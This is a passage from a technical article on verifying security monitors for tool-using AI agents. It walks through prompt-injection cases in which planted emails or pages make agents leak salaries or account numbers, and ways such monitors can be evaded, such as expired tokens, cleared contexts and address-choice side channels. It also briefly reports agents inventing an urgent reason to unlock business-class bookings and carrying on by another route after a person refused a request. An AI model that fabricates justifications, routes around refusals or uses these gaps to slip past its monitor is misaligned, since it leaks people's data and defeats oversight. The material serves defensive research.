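| `read_payroll` | {S} | {S} |
| `save_note` | {S} | {S} |
| `clear_context` | ∅ | ∅ |
| `fetch_page` | {U} | {U} |
| `read_note` | {U} | {U,S} |
| `send_mail` | call allowed | salaries leak |

The agent copies the salaries into its notes before clearing the context. It later reads an instruction on the web page to open the notes and email them. At that point the monitor's record contains only U, so policy (b) allows the email.

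A search that ignores clearing misses this leak. In its model, S stays in the state after `read_payroll`, so `fetch_page` leads to {U,S}, where the monitor denies the email. The search therefore reports "safe", although the real monitor no longer has S in its state and allows the email.

Adding `clear_context` to the model isn't enough, because the violation test then loses S as well. The model needs one set for the monitor's record, which the guards read, and another for the effects of the text actually in the context, which the violation test reads. It also needs an effect N, meaning "the notes contain sensitive text", that clearing doesn't remove. `save_note` adds N if the context contains S, and `read_note` brings S back into the context if N is present. With U and S in both sets, plus N, there are at most 32 states, so the search is still small.

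The shortest violation now has six steps, so an operator who kept the earlier bound of three calls would miss the leak. The better fix is to have the monitor store the context's labels with the file and restore them when the agent reads it. Policy (b) would then block the email.

A summary made by compaction needs the same treatment, since it can preserve a salary or an injected instruction. The task description that an agent writes for a new sub-agent needs it too.

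### The leaky and the fenced summariser

A monitor that returns a revoked tool combines revocation with clearing. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses when this is safe, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. One of the paper's monitors tracks which tools the agent currently holds, and allows calls to those tools and no others. The monitor can grant tools when the agent reads trusted input, and it revokes a fixed set of tools when the agent reads untrusted content.

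In the "leaky summariser", a user, Alice, asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent plans to look up her private account number, read the email and show her a summary. None of these steps uses the web, but the agent also has a tool, Fetch, that loads web pages. The email comes from an attacker and tells the agent to load a web address that contains the account number. Here the monitor revokes nothing when the agent reads the email, so it allows the call to Fetch, and the attacker receives the number.

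The "fenced summariser" has the same plan and tools, but its monitor revokes Fetch as the agent reads the email. The model may still obey the email and propose a Fetch call, but the monitor refuses it and the attacker sees nothing. Zhu and Wang's fence is instead a barrier inside the service that carries out the effect.

Looking up the number adds the effect S, reading the email adds U, and Fetch has X. A search that ignored revocation would correctly reject the leaky summariser, but it would also reject the fenced one, a false alarm.

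Dongol judges both by "relative security", which compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. An agent is relatively secure if the only pairs of secret values an attacker can tell apart by using it are pairs the attacker could also tell apart through the reference agent. An assistant that sends Alice's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can pass this test, because the disclosure is part of its task.

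The main theorem establishes that, for every plan, the agent is relatively secure if the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently revoking every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call, that the model's decisions about when to obey don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers, and that the attacker can't observe timing. It also requires the plan to be fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it doesn't apply to an agent that chooses each call as it goes, like the office assistant.

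The timing of revocation also matters. Dongol considers agents whose plans revoke the sending tool with an explicit command. If the plan revokes the tool only after reading the email and then a secret, an injected call can send the secret before the revocation. Revoking the tool between the two reads is still too late, because the agent's memory may already hold private data from an earlier session. Only a plan that revokes the tool before the first untrusted read is secure against every injected call.

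An agent that handles one request after another eventually needs its revoked tools restored. In Dongol's "stale loop", the agent reads a confidential report each day, posts it to Alice's private workspace and then reads an email. Reading the report gives the agent the Send tool, and reading the email revokes it. On the second day, the new report restores Send while the first day's email is still in the context. The agent follows that email's instructions and sends the new report to the attacker. An accumulating model would miss this leak because it would treat Send as revoked from the first email onwards.

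The "session loop" fixes the problem by granting Send only when the agent starts a fresh session, which empties the context. The agent therefore never holds Send while it can see an attacker's email. Dongol proves this version secure as long as the model doesn't make injected calls forever, and recommends that monitors restore revoked tools only when a fresh session starts. This assumes that a fresh session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content. Memory that carries over between sessions, such as the notes file, would break that assumption.

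Under relative security, revoking a tool can make a passing agent fail the test. Suppose the plan sends a secret to the attacker, and an injection also makes the agent fetch an address containing that secret. The agent passes because the reference agent discloses the secret too. If the operator revokes Send, the reference agent discloses nothing, but the injected fetch still leaks the secret, so the agent fails. This can't happen under the trifecta definition, where a violation depends on a single sequence of calls.

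### *APPA*: getting past a refusal

Waiting for a fresh session is inconvenient mid-task, so *APPA* offers other ways to continue after the monitor refuses a call. Besides its log of effects, it keeps a label for the context that records the set of people who may see the contents and a level of trust. When the agent reads something new, *APPA* narrows the set to people who may see both the old and the new material, and keeps the lower of the two trust levels.

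For example, a context might be open to Ann, Bob and Carol. If the agent reads a file that only Ann and Bob may see, it can no longer email Carol. Further reading can't reverse this, because the label can only narrow. With three people and two trust levels, it can narrow at most four times. Like the cautious checker described earlier, *APPA* tests the label that a call would produce, so it catches a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step.

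An ordinary monitor of this kind would block the email to Carol for the rest of the session. *APPA* is "recoverable" because it searches for registered steps that would make the refused call acceptable, and reports them to the agent:

- If the call lacks a prerequisite, the agent can complete it first.
- An authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, can approve that exact call. The approval leaves the label unchanged and doesn't extend to any later call.
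- A trusted program can remove the sensitive parts of the data, or assign a label to data that arrived without one.
- If a read would narrow the label, the agent can do the reading in a temporary copy of itself, called a child branch.

If a rule forbids a call once a particular effect has occurred, no later action can undo that effect, and only an authority with a registered right to waive the rule can approve the call.

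The child branch starts with a copy of the parent's context and label. If it started with a clean label, an agent could read the payroll, create a child with the salaries in its context and have the child email them. After the child reads the untrusted page, *APPA* can discard the child's context and return only a short answer in a format the parent fixed beforehand, such as a yes or no, a bounded number or a choice from a list. The parent never reads the page, so its label doesn't have to narrow. If the child sends an email, the shared effect log still records it.

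A label can disappear when the child returns its answer to the parent. A hostile page can make the child pick a false answer that fits the format, and a number limited to a fixed range can still reveal a salary. *APPA* leaves the operator to decide whether the parent may treat the answer as trusted or show it to more people. Allowing either one endorses or declassifies the data, so a verifier has to model it as clearing a label. The verifier also has to model each possible approval as an extra way to make a call that the guard would otherwise deny.

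*APPA* tested its system with three models on two sets of tasks and reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. On AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark of attacks on agents, the protected agents completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of tasks, depending on the model and the prompt. On Bench-Corp, a set of office tasks created for the paper, they completed between 87% and 91%. Without enforcement, agents completed slightly more of the office tasks, 90.0% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of runs.

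Two configurations of FIDES, a Microsoft system that also tracks labels, completed at most 46% of the office tasks and let through at least 26% of the attacks. This comparison is weak evidence of how FIDES performs in general, because the policies written for it left out several rules the tasks depended on, such as exact recipients and required approvals. The 1,320 runs also repeat only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be.

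The clearest evidence that recovery helps comes from removing parts of *APPA*. One model completed 88% of the office tasks with the full system, 56.5% without child branches, and only 35% without the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in either reduced version, so blocking calls was enough to stop these attacks. The recovery steps let the agent complete more of its tasks.

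## Tools that become available only under conditions

Operators often make one tool depend on another, for example by letting a coding agent commit its changes only after it has run the tests. In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in public GitHub projects that contain an instruction file for coding agents. They found rules about the order of actions in 90% of the projects and, in over 40%, nested conditions such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official API. The paper doesn't give the number of projects behind these percentages. The files are instructions to the model, so the figures measure what developers ask for, and a monitor may not enforce any of these rules.

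A prerequisite makes a tool available only after another call or a person's approval. An exclusion makes a tool unavailable alongside or after another tool. A tool can also appear partway through a session, for example once the user has logged in. A verifier can ignore any of these conditions by treating the tool as always available.

| Condition | Order-preserving? | Is ignoring it sound? | Precision lost |
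|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Yes | Yes | False alarms, mainly when the agent can't meet the prerequisite |
| Exclusion | No | Yes | False alarms for policies that depend on the exclusion, such as (b) and (c) |
| Tool appears later, but is on the verifier's list | Yes, if earlier effects or an outside event unlock it | Yes | False alarms if the tool never appears |
| Tool appears later and is not on the list | Unknown | No | The search can miss violations |

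Ignoring the condition on a tool only adds calls to the model, so every real session still has a matching path in the search, but leaving the tool off the list removes calls that the real agent may be able to make.

This reasoning applies only to the verifier's model. If the monitor loses a condition, the agent can make calls that the condition would have blocked. In one of FAVA's test cases, the language model that extracts rules from text missed a project's requirements about tests and exports, and FAVA then allowed an action that broke them.

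### Prerequisites

A prerequisite that the agent can meet by itself delays access to a tool but doesn't change which effects are reachable. In the earlier example, where the assistant had to call `sign_in` before opening the payroll, dropping that rule would have left the closure unchanged. Dropping a prerequisite changes the verdict in three situations: the agent cannot meet it, meeting it triggers an exclusion, or its absence is part of the definition of a violation. For example, if the violation is a payment without approval, a search that ignores the approval rule will report a payment that the rule prevents.

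Some prerequisites depend on a call's result. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail agent that may open an order only after successfully looking up the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. A verifier can assume that every lookup succeeds, because a prerequisite is a positive guard, so the assumption can add available calls but never remove them.

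The same assumption is dangerous when a result blocks later calls. In a travel-booking example from *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), an agent must check the distance before it books anything, and a distance below 500 km rules out flights on that route. The check always adds the effect "checked" and sometimes adds "short". A verifier has to search both outcomes. If it assumed every distance was short, it would conclude that the agent can never book a flight, and would miss any violation that involves one.

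MENTOR's monitor also tracks each route separately. A verifier could merge all routes into one "checked" effect and still be sound, because one check would then unlock every booking in the model. Merging "short" the same way would be unsound, because one short route would block all flights in the model while the real agent could still fly on longer routes.

The agent can meet other prerequisites just by claiming that they are met. The travel manual allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat, and Anand and colleagues found that agents often invented the urgent reason. AgentCap requires each request to declare an intent from an approved list, but the model supplies the intent. If an agent can meet a condition just by asserting it, a verifier should treat that condition as already met.

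Exclusions can also leave an agent unable to finish its task, because a permitted call may disable a tool it needs later. Anand and colleagues model the session as a game between the agent and its environment, and block calls after which the agent can no longer be sure of complying with the manual. With positive guards alone, no call can disable another tool.

### FAVA: why a rejected action stays rejected

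FAVA checks actions at run time. A language model first turns the task and the record of earlier calls into a structured list of data, actions and obligations. An ordinary program converts the list into a graph, in which labels such as "secret" follow data from one step to the next. Before each action with outside effects, a constraint solver checks the graph against the policy. Two of its rules look like this, where v is a step in the session:

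A[v, commit] ⇒ Seen(tests_passed, v)

¬(H[v, secret] ∧ A[v, net:send])

A means that the step has a permission, and H means that it carries a label. The first rule allows a commit only if an earlier step established that the tests passed. The second forbids a step that carries secret data from sending data to the network.

Zhang and colleagues show that if FAVA rejects an action, it will also reject that action after the graph gains more taint. This is because the second rule forbids a combination of a label and a permission, and adding labels can't remove a combination that already exists.

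This result does not cover two kinds of addition. A sanitizer, such as a trusted program that redacts secrets, removes a label, so FAVA may now allow a message it rejected before. A fact such as "tests passed" meets a prerequisite, so FAVA may now allow a commit it rejected before. Zhang and colleagues regard both as satisfying an explicit rule, and therefore not as weakening the policy.

Adding taint to an effect set reduces the calls a policy allows, while adding facts such as "tests passed" increases them. A policy that uses both is therefore neither order-preserving nor order-reversing. The distinction gives a verifier another way to handle effects that may or may not occur, without branching over every outcome. It can keep a lower and an upper limit on what the monitor has recorded, then test each guard with the most facts and the least taint, and test for violations with the most taint.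 For example, the inbox always adds S and only sometimes adds U. The verifier would test the rule "deny email after U" against {S}, where the rule allows the email, and so would find the leak that it missed when it assumed {U,S}. This method produces some false alarms, because the two limits may combine facts and taint that never occur together.

Facts can also go out of date. FAVA's commit rule requires only that the tests passed at some earlier point, so an agent could pass the tests, change the code and commit the untested version. A verifier that defined a violation as "a commit without tests passed" would approve this policy. To catch the problem, the model needs another effect, "code changed since the last test", which a new test run clears.

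On two public benchmarks, OpenAgentSafety and OctoBench, FAVA blocked 497 of 504 unauthorized cases, but also 69 of 72 benign ones (54 of 56 on OpenAgentSafety and 15 of 16 on OctoBench). A monitor that blocked everything would have matched FAVA's 84.4% accuracy on OpenAgentSafety and scored higher on OctoBench, with 92.6% against FAVA's 90.8%.

FAVA made no mistakes on 225 further cases from two smaller sets. However, the benchmark had already supplied the evidence of each violation in 190 of them, and two of the comparison systems also scored 100% on those.

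Conditional rules are probably not the main cause of the overblocking. FAVA refuses any action that still looks sensitive or ambiguous in the extracted description, even when the solver finds no violation. Zhang and colleagues also trace errors to the extraction step. In one case, an agent had to send an apology that quoted an offensive remark, and FAVA treated the quotation as new abuse.

### AgentCap: permissions with prerequisites and exclusions

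The operator defines AgentCap's short-lived permissions in a policy file with five kinds of block:

- `grant` defines one permission, including its prerequisites, allowed intents, lifetime, maximum number of calls and the trust score an agent needs.
- `deny_combination` names groups of permissions that an agent may not hold together.
- `delegation` sets which types of agent may pass permissions to which others. The copy covers the same action and resource, and can't last longer or allow more calls than the original.
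- `on_trust` revokes permissions when an agent's trust score falls below a threshold.
- `workflow` lists the permissions that a legitimate task needs. Only the pre-deployment analyser reads this block.

In the banking policy, for example, a permission for `send_money` requires a valid permission for `get_balance`, lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. AgentCap issues a permission, as a signed token, only if the request passes seven checks. These cover the prerequisites, the exclusions, the trust score and the source of protected arguments such as the recipient.

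Every refusal lowers the trust score by 30%, including a refusal for a missing prerequisite. Agents start at 0.8 by default, which is also the score that `send_money` requires. One refusal therefore blocks `send_money` until the agent has had 79 normal outcomes in a row, and a third consecutive refusal sandboxes the agent. A verifier can ignore the trust score, since a low score only reduces the calls an agent can make.

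Besides checking which pairs of permissions an agent can hold at once, the analyser reports the largest set that an agent can hold and any workflow that the rules make impossible. In the customer-service policy described earlier, it found that 6 of the 28 pairs were prohibited. The banking policy had a rule conflict like the one that made `delete_customer` unreachable in the customer-service policy. After Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao corrected the conflict, the analyser found that 9 of the 55 pairs were prohibited, that sensitive data had no route out, and that all six workflows were possible. The analyser was therefore useful for finding rules that block too much, but neither policy contained a leak for it to detect.

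On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attack cases, the monitor cut the share of successful attacks from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, but the agent completed 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks when no attack was present. With the older GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded. Some of these only needed the agent to write a reply, which no check on tool calls can stop. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy had left unprotected.

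### What a check of pairs can miss

AgentCap turns every ban on a larger set into bans on pairs, so its list of pairs describes the exclusions completely. The exclusions permit a set if they permit every pair within it.

The analyser's search for leaks also works on pairs, looking for sensitive data together with outside communication. An agent that can't hold that pair can't hold the whole trifecta. This check is stricter than a check for the trifecta, because it also flags an agent that opens the payroll and sends email but never reads untrusted input.

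Other dangerous combinations may need three permissions, no two of which are dangerous together, and a list of pairs won't reveal them. Examining the largest set an agent can hold helps only partly at best, because the dangerous three may not all be in it. Checking every triple would be easy, since the customer-service policy has 56 and the banking policy has 165. A list of pairs also can't show that two permissions together unlock a third.

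Expiry is a more serious problem. AgentCap refuses a new permission if it would create a forbidden combination with permissions the agent already holds in the session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't specify whether an expired token still counts as held. If it does, an exclusion lasts for the rest of the session, and the analysis of pairs covers calls made at different times.

Suppose instead that expired tokens don't count, and that the policy forbids holding `read_payroll` and `send_mail` together. The agent opens the payroll, waits 30 seconds for the token to expire, then requests permission to send email. AgentCap grants it because the agent no longer holds the first permission. But the salaries are still in the agent's context, so it can put them in the email. The payroll can therefore leak even if the analyser has correctly established that no agent can hold both permissions at once.

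The check on protected arguments might stop this email if an attacker had supplied the address, but not if the user had. A better solution is to record S when the agent opens the payroll and test exclusions against that record, which doesn't expire with the token. If it isn't known how a monitor treats expired tokens, verification should assume that the monitor ignores them.

### Tools added during a session

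Suppose the office assistant has only `fetch_page`, `read_payroll` and `calculator`. It has no egress tool, so the search returns "safe". During a session, a connected server adds `post_comment`, which publishes text on a public website. If the monitor allows tools it has no rule for, the agent can fetch a page, open the payroll and post the salaries. If the operator had listed `post_comment` from the start, the search would have found this trace, even if it ignored the condition that makes the tool appear.

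Servers have ordinary reasons to add tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions code editors that offer different tools for different file types, tools that appear once the user grants a permission, and plugins loaded while the program runs.

MCP restricted this practice in July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server's tool list may change over time and may depend on the caller's authorization, but it must not change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. A login that gives the client new credentials can therefore still unlock tools. The protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that servers announce changes to subscribed clients. The July revision also has servers state how long a client may treat a list as fresh, according to Model Context Protocol's changelog (2026). Until that period ends, a client may be working from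 an outdated list.

Refusing every unlisted tool, as recommended earlier, works only if the monitor can recognise the listed ones. It can't identify them by name alone, because MCP doesn't require tool names or server names to be unique across servers. A new tool called `search` could be mistaken for an approved one with the same name.

A tool may also change while its name stays the same. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 MCP servers through their published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%. Adding tools was also among the most common changes.

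*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found that 75.2% of servers in the public MCP registry never changed during 89 days. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found that 51.1% of the registry's servers with more than one version had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. The two results are compatible because most servers in Kraishan's data had published only one version, so the 4,547 that changed make up 21% of the whole registry.

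Neither study could detect changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. Kraishan recommends that the registry store them, and that clients record each server's address and package fingerprint and alert the user when either changes. None of these studies measured how often tools change during a session.

A client can also test whether a tool still behaves as it did when the operator approved it. In a 16-task experiment in *ProbeID* (2026), this kind of check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7% after someone had swapped a tool. A verifier still can't assume that the check will catch every substitution.

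If the search finds a violation after the operator adds a new tool, the tool may still be safe in the current session. Suppose the policy denies `fetch_page` after S but allows `read_payroll` after U, and the new tool is `send_mail`. From ∅, the agent can fetch a page, open the payroll and send an email. A session at {S} can no longer fetch a page, so a search from {S} finds no violation. The monitor could allow the tool in that session and refuse it in new ones.

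### Human approval

An approval is a prerequisite that someone other than the agent has to meet. A verifier that treats "approval required" as "unreachable" assumes that this person will always refuse. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, but most developers in the Anthropic experiment described earlier approved a clearly dangerous command.

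People may also not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

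The verifier should therefore assume that the person may approve a call at any time. Suppose `send_mail` always requires approval, and the assistant has every other tool except the inbox. The model needs a step `approve_mail`, which is always available and adds an effect A, and the guard on `send_mail` requires A. The search then finds the sequence `fetch_page`, `read_payroll`, `approve_mail`, `send_mail`.

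Running the search again without `approve_mail` finds no violation, so a leak is possible only if someone approves an email. If both runs had found a violation, the policy would be unsafe however carefully people read the prompts, whereas if neither had, its safety wouldn't depend on their attention. An operator could also look for the violation that needs the fewest approvals, although multiple prompts answered by the same tired person are not independent safeguards.

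The model also has to include how long an approval lasts. If A stays in the state, as it does after "always allow", the agent can get approval to send email before it has anything to leak, then fetch the page, open the payroll and send the email. *APPA* prevents this by tying each approval to one exact call, though the person can still approve the wrong call.

Products differ in what a single approval covers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems, most of which request approval for individual commands or calls. Others request it for a whole plan, or only when an operation would leave the sandbox. Approving a plan can reduce what the agent can reach, but only if the monitor then restricts the agent to that plan.

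Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests and watched the agent carry on by another route. The search without approvals covers this case because it includes every route that needs no permission.

The approver may be an automated system. Anthropic has made auto mode, in which Claude Code works without asking the user about each action, the default on several of its plans. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. A verifier should still allow for wrong answers from an automated approver, especially if that approver reads the same untrusted text as the agent. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but a client can follow the protocol without offering that option.

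An operator may decide that an email a person has approved is not a violation, even if it contains the payroll. Meta's rule similarly lets an agent combine all three properties under supervision. The search without `approve_mail` suits such an operator, and its "safe" verdict means that no salaries leave unless someone approves the email.

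## Effects that depend on a call's arguments

The effects of many tools depend on the arguments they are called with. For example, whether an email leaves the company depends on its recipient.

A verifier that ignores arguments has to give each tool every effect that any of its calls could have. Under this worst-case labelling, `fetch_page` has both U and X, which the running example has so far simplified to U. The four policies then fare as follows:

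| Policy | `fetch_page` has U | `fetch_page` has U and X |
|---|---|---|
| (a) everything allowed | unsafe | unsafe |
| (b) no email after U and S | safe | unsafe: `fetch_page`, `read_payroll`, `fetch_page` |
| (c) never both U and S | safe | safe |
| (d) policy (c) plus the inbox | unsafe | unsafe |

Policy (b) fails because it restricts only email, so the agent can still send the salaries out in a web address. The simpler label did not show this leak. Policy (c) stays safe because it already denies `fetch_page` after S.

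The operator can repair (b) by also denying `fetch_page` once U and S have both occurred. An agent that opens the payroll first can then fetch one page but not a second. The cautious violation test, which checks the state after the call, would reject that one fetch because the fetch adds U to a state that already contains S. That would be a false alarm because the page's text arrives after the request is sent and so can't have influenced the address. The cautious test is still right for a browser that runs a page's scripts, because those scripts can send further requests.

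Worst-case labels also cause problems when they are accurate. Once the agent has read a web page, the repaired policy stops it from emailing the payroll to the head of personnel. The problem is worse for a shell tool, which gets all three effects, so its first call is already a violation under the cautious test. Every policy that ever allows the shell therefore fails, and the result is of no use to the operator of a coding agent.

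Inspecting a tool's code often can't narrow its label. *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a mail skill whose code always calls `send_email(body)`. In a harmless version, the written instructions tell the model to fill the body from a fixed template, while in a malicious version they tell it to copy a password into the body. The code and interface are identical, and the difference first shows up in the arguments of an actual call. A reviewer who sees only the code and interface has to reach the same decision about both versions, so a sound review has to keep the monitor in place for both.

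### Splitting a tool into classes of calls

The cheapest refinement leaves the search as it is and gives the model more tools. The monitor sorts each call into a class according to its arguments, and each class has its own effects and guard. For the office assistant, the classes might be:

| Class | Calls it covers | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| `mail_internal` | every recipient is an employee | none |
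| `mail_external` | any other email | X |
| `fetch_listed` | the exact address is on a fixed list | U |
| `fetch_other` | any other address | U and X |

A revised policy (b) denies `mail_external` and `fetch_other` once U and S have both occurred, and allows everything else. The search still visits at most eight states and finds no violation. Under this policy, the agent can open the payroll, read any number of listed salary surveys and email a comparison to the head of personnel. Each extra class requires one more guard evaluation per state. When several arguments matter, the numbers of classes multiply, so three kinds of recipient and two kinds of attachment make six classes.

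The result is sound if the classes cover every possible call and each label includes the effects of every call in its class. The "any other" rows ensure the first condition, but the labels are easier to get wrong. An email to ten colleagues and one stranger has to count as external, and so does an email to a company mailing list that has outside subscribers. If the monitor identifies employees by checking that an address ends in `example.com`, it will also treat `eve@notexample.com` as an employee's address.

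An agent restricted to a fixed list of web addresses can still leak small amounts of data, because its choice of address conveys information to anyone who can see the server's logs. A choice among 1,024 addresses conveys up to 10 bits, so two fetches are enough to leak a five-digit salary. If the operator lists whole sites instead of exact addresses, the agent can leak much more, because it can append its own text to the address.

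### Comparing policies with a solver

Some rules can't be expressed with a few classes. A refund limit may depend on the amount, the customer's country and who is asking, so the operator would rather write it as a condition on those values. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, developed an open-source language called Cedar for rules like this. AWS places a gateway between an agent and its remote tools, and the gateway blocks every call that no Cedar rule allows. For each call, the gateway builds a request from the user's identity, the tool's name and the arguments. In an example from AWS, an agent asks to refund 450, and the gateway allows it because the user name is `refund-agent` and the amount is below 500.

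A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) can check such a rule for every amount and user name at once, which testing cannot do. The satisfiability problem described earlier has only true-or-false variables. An SMT solver such as Z3 also handles variables that stand for numbers or text, and it applies the ordinary rules for them, for instance that no number is both below 500 and above 600. Given a formula, it returns "satisfiable" with values that make the formula true, "unsatisfiable" if no such values exist, or "unknown" if it cannot determine which. To prove that a policy never allows something, one has the solver search all possible values for a case in which the policy does allow it, and a result of "unsatisfiable" proves that there is none.

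Suppose someone rewrites the refund rule, with u for the user name and a for the amount:

Old: u = "refund-agent" ∧ a < 500

New: u = "refund-agent" ∧ a ≤ 500

The old policy contains the new one if the new one allows nothing that the old one refuses. The solver therefore looks for a call that satisfies New ∧ ¬Old:

u = "refund-agent" ∧ a ≤ 500 ∧ (u ≠ "refund-agent" ∨ a ≥ 500)

The first condition rules out u ≠ "refund-agent", which leaves a ≤ 500 and a ≥ 500. The solver returns a = 500, so the edit allows one more amount. The reverse query, Old ∧ ¬New, is unsatisfiable because it requires an amount both below and above 500, so every call allowed before the edit is still allowed.

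Containment also saves work in the effect-set search. If New ∧ ¬Old is unsatisfiable, the edit allows no new calls, so a policy already found safe doesn't need another search. The solver can also test a single policy. For example, if asked whether Old allows any a < 0, it returns a value such as a = −1, because the rule doesn't exclude negative refunds. If the refund tool accepts negative amounts, the agent could charge customers.

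How well this works depends on the policy language. According to AWS's *Limitations*, Cedar has no floating-point numbers, and it offers patterns with `*` as a wildcard instead of regular expressions. These omissions inconvenience policy authors but make policies easier for a solver to analyse. A solver could compare the patterns `*example.com` and `*@example.com` and return an address that matches only the first, like Eve's.

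AWS had used the method on its own permissions long before agents. AWS says its engine, Zelkova, applies SMT solving to the policies that control access to cloud accounts and storage. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a similar framework, built on Z3, for rules in its Common Expression Language. Google is concerned that agents now write policies themselves, and that an agent that fits a policy to the existing tests may produce one that fails on other inputs.

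NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, has a prover that examines the sandbox's own settings. *Policy Prover*, a guide to the prover, explains that it turns network rules, file paths and process settings into Z3 constraints and checks whether any concrete values satisfy a dangerous property. Settings that look safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, a read-only file system may contain a mounted folder that is writable, or a wildcard in a port range may turn a short list of permitted connections into a very long one.

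### From single calls to sequences

A containment proof for Cedar or the Common Expression Language covers one request at a time. Proving that no single refund reaches 500 doesn't stop an agent from making two refunds of 450 on the same order. Similarly, each of the three calls that leak the payroll under policy (a) can satisfy every rule about its own arguments.

A verifier can combine the two methods by using the solver inside the effect-set search. Let g_t(s, x) be the guard on tool t in state s with arguments x, and let add_t(x) be the effects of that call. The search should include a step from s to s ∪ A whenever some x satisfies

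g_t(s, x) ∧ add_t(x) = A.

The verifier needs one query for each combination of state, tool and possible effect set A. With eight states, five tools and eight possible effect sets, that is at most 320 queries. The counterexamples are also more useful, because the solver supplies actual arguments, such as the address that carries the salaries. If the solver returns "unknown", the verifier has to include the step. The state still doesn't store arguments from earlier calls, so a limit on the total refunded per order needs its own stored effects.

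AWS Greenlight, a commercial product that AWS offered as a preview in December 2026, also searches sequences of tool calls. It uses a language model to draft rules from a company's procedures and from logs of past tool calls. People then approve the rules, and a gateway or sandbox enforces them. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson explains that before a rule takes effect, a solver checks every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. Rules can also depend on what has already happened in the task. Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026) reports that the service flags combinations of permissions that could allow unintended actions, which is close to what the effect-set search checks for.

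The limits that Dickson found in AWS's documentation are also familiar. The analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so its proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling. The permission check covers only the gateway that the operator names, so the agent might still be able to reach another. Some questions get no conclusive answer. An AWS director told Millward that Greenlight gives "100 percent enforcement", which can be true only of the rules as written and of calls that pass through the gateway.

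### Rules that misread a tool's arguments

A solver can prove properties of a rule that never works in practice. Suppose a rule denies a `send_mail` call if the argument `recipient` is outside the company, but the tool names that argument `to`. A monitor that skips rules it can't evaluate will never apply this one, and a monitor that refuses calls on an error will block every email. The solver may miss the mistake because it treats `recipient` as an ordinary variable and proves that the rule blocks every outside address.

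Yu and colleagues, whose language model produced the rule that blocked its own login tools, found this fault repeatedly. The static checks that caught 37% of their airline rules (29 of 79) also repaired or rejected 7 of 53 rules for a retailer. Some of these rules read arguments that their tools don't accept. The model also required confirmation for eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed the user's approval to look up a flight's status. The checks compare each rule with the tools' published argument lists and two small tables, without a solver or a language model, so there is little reason to skip them. They were still needed with a stronger model, since 6 of the 91 candidate rules from a frontier model also read a missing argument.

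A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore tested their rules on recorded sessions of an agent that had run without them. In their development domain, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in sessions where the agent completed its task correctly. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports that Greenlight similarly lets teams see which recorded calls a proposed change would block before they accept it.

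### Requiring sensitive arguments to come from trusted sources

A user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and an attacker's message tells the agent to pay $100 to a different account. Both calls use the same tool and amount. Unless the operator has a complete list of acceptable payees, a monitor can't distinguish the calls by their argument values alone, so it has to track where the account number came from.

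*ToolFence* starts from this case. Before the agent reads anything else, a separate language model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. This model receives only the request and the descriptions of trusted tools, so an attacker's text can't reach it. Each permission specifies a tool, an effect, the allowed sources for its arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses. For the bill, the list would include one payment, with the recipient taken from the file the user named.

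The monitor then tracks these permissions in a Petri net, a model in which an action requires certain tokens and consumes them. A user's request can create a permission token, but a tool result can only serve as evidence for filling in a value, such as the account number. A payment to the account in the bill matches the token and consumes it. A payment to the attacker's account doesn't match, and a second payment to the right account has no token left.

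A fixed list can leave out a step that the task needs. If the user asks for a reply with a file attached, the agent may first have to search a cloud drive. An isolated language model then reviews the proposed call and can add a narrow permission, and the monitor checks the call again. This allows the agent to complete more tasks, but a verifier has to include every permission the reviewer might grant, just as it includes every approval a person might give.

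On the AgentDojo benchmark with the model Qwen3-max, *ToolFence* reduced the share of successful attacks from 21.2% to zero, while the share of tasks the agent completed when no attack was present fell by 2 percentage points. The tests covered four benchmarks and four models, including attacks through poisoned tool descriptions and poisoned memory, and ToolFence had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success in 15 combinations. On the timed tasks, ToolFence made the agent take 1.63 times as long, while CaMeL, an older defence that tracks the source of every value, made it take 12.95 times as long.

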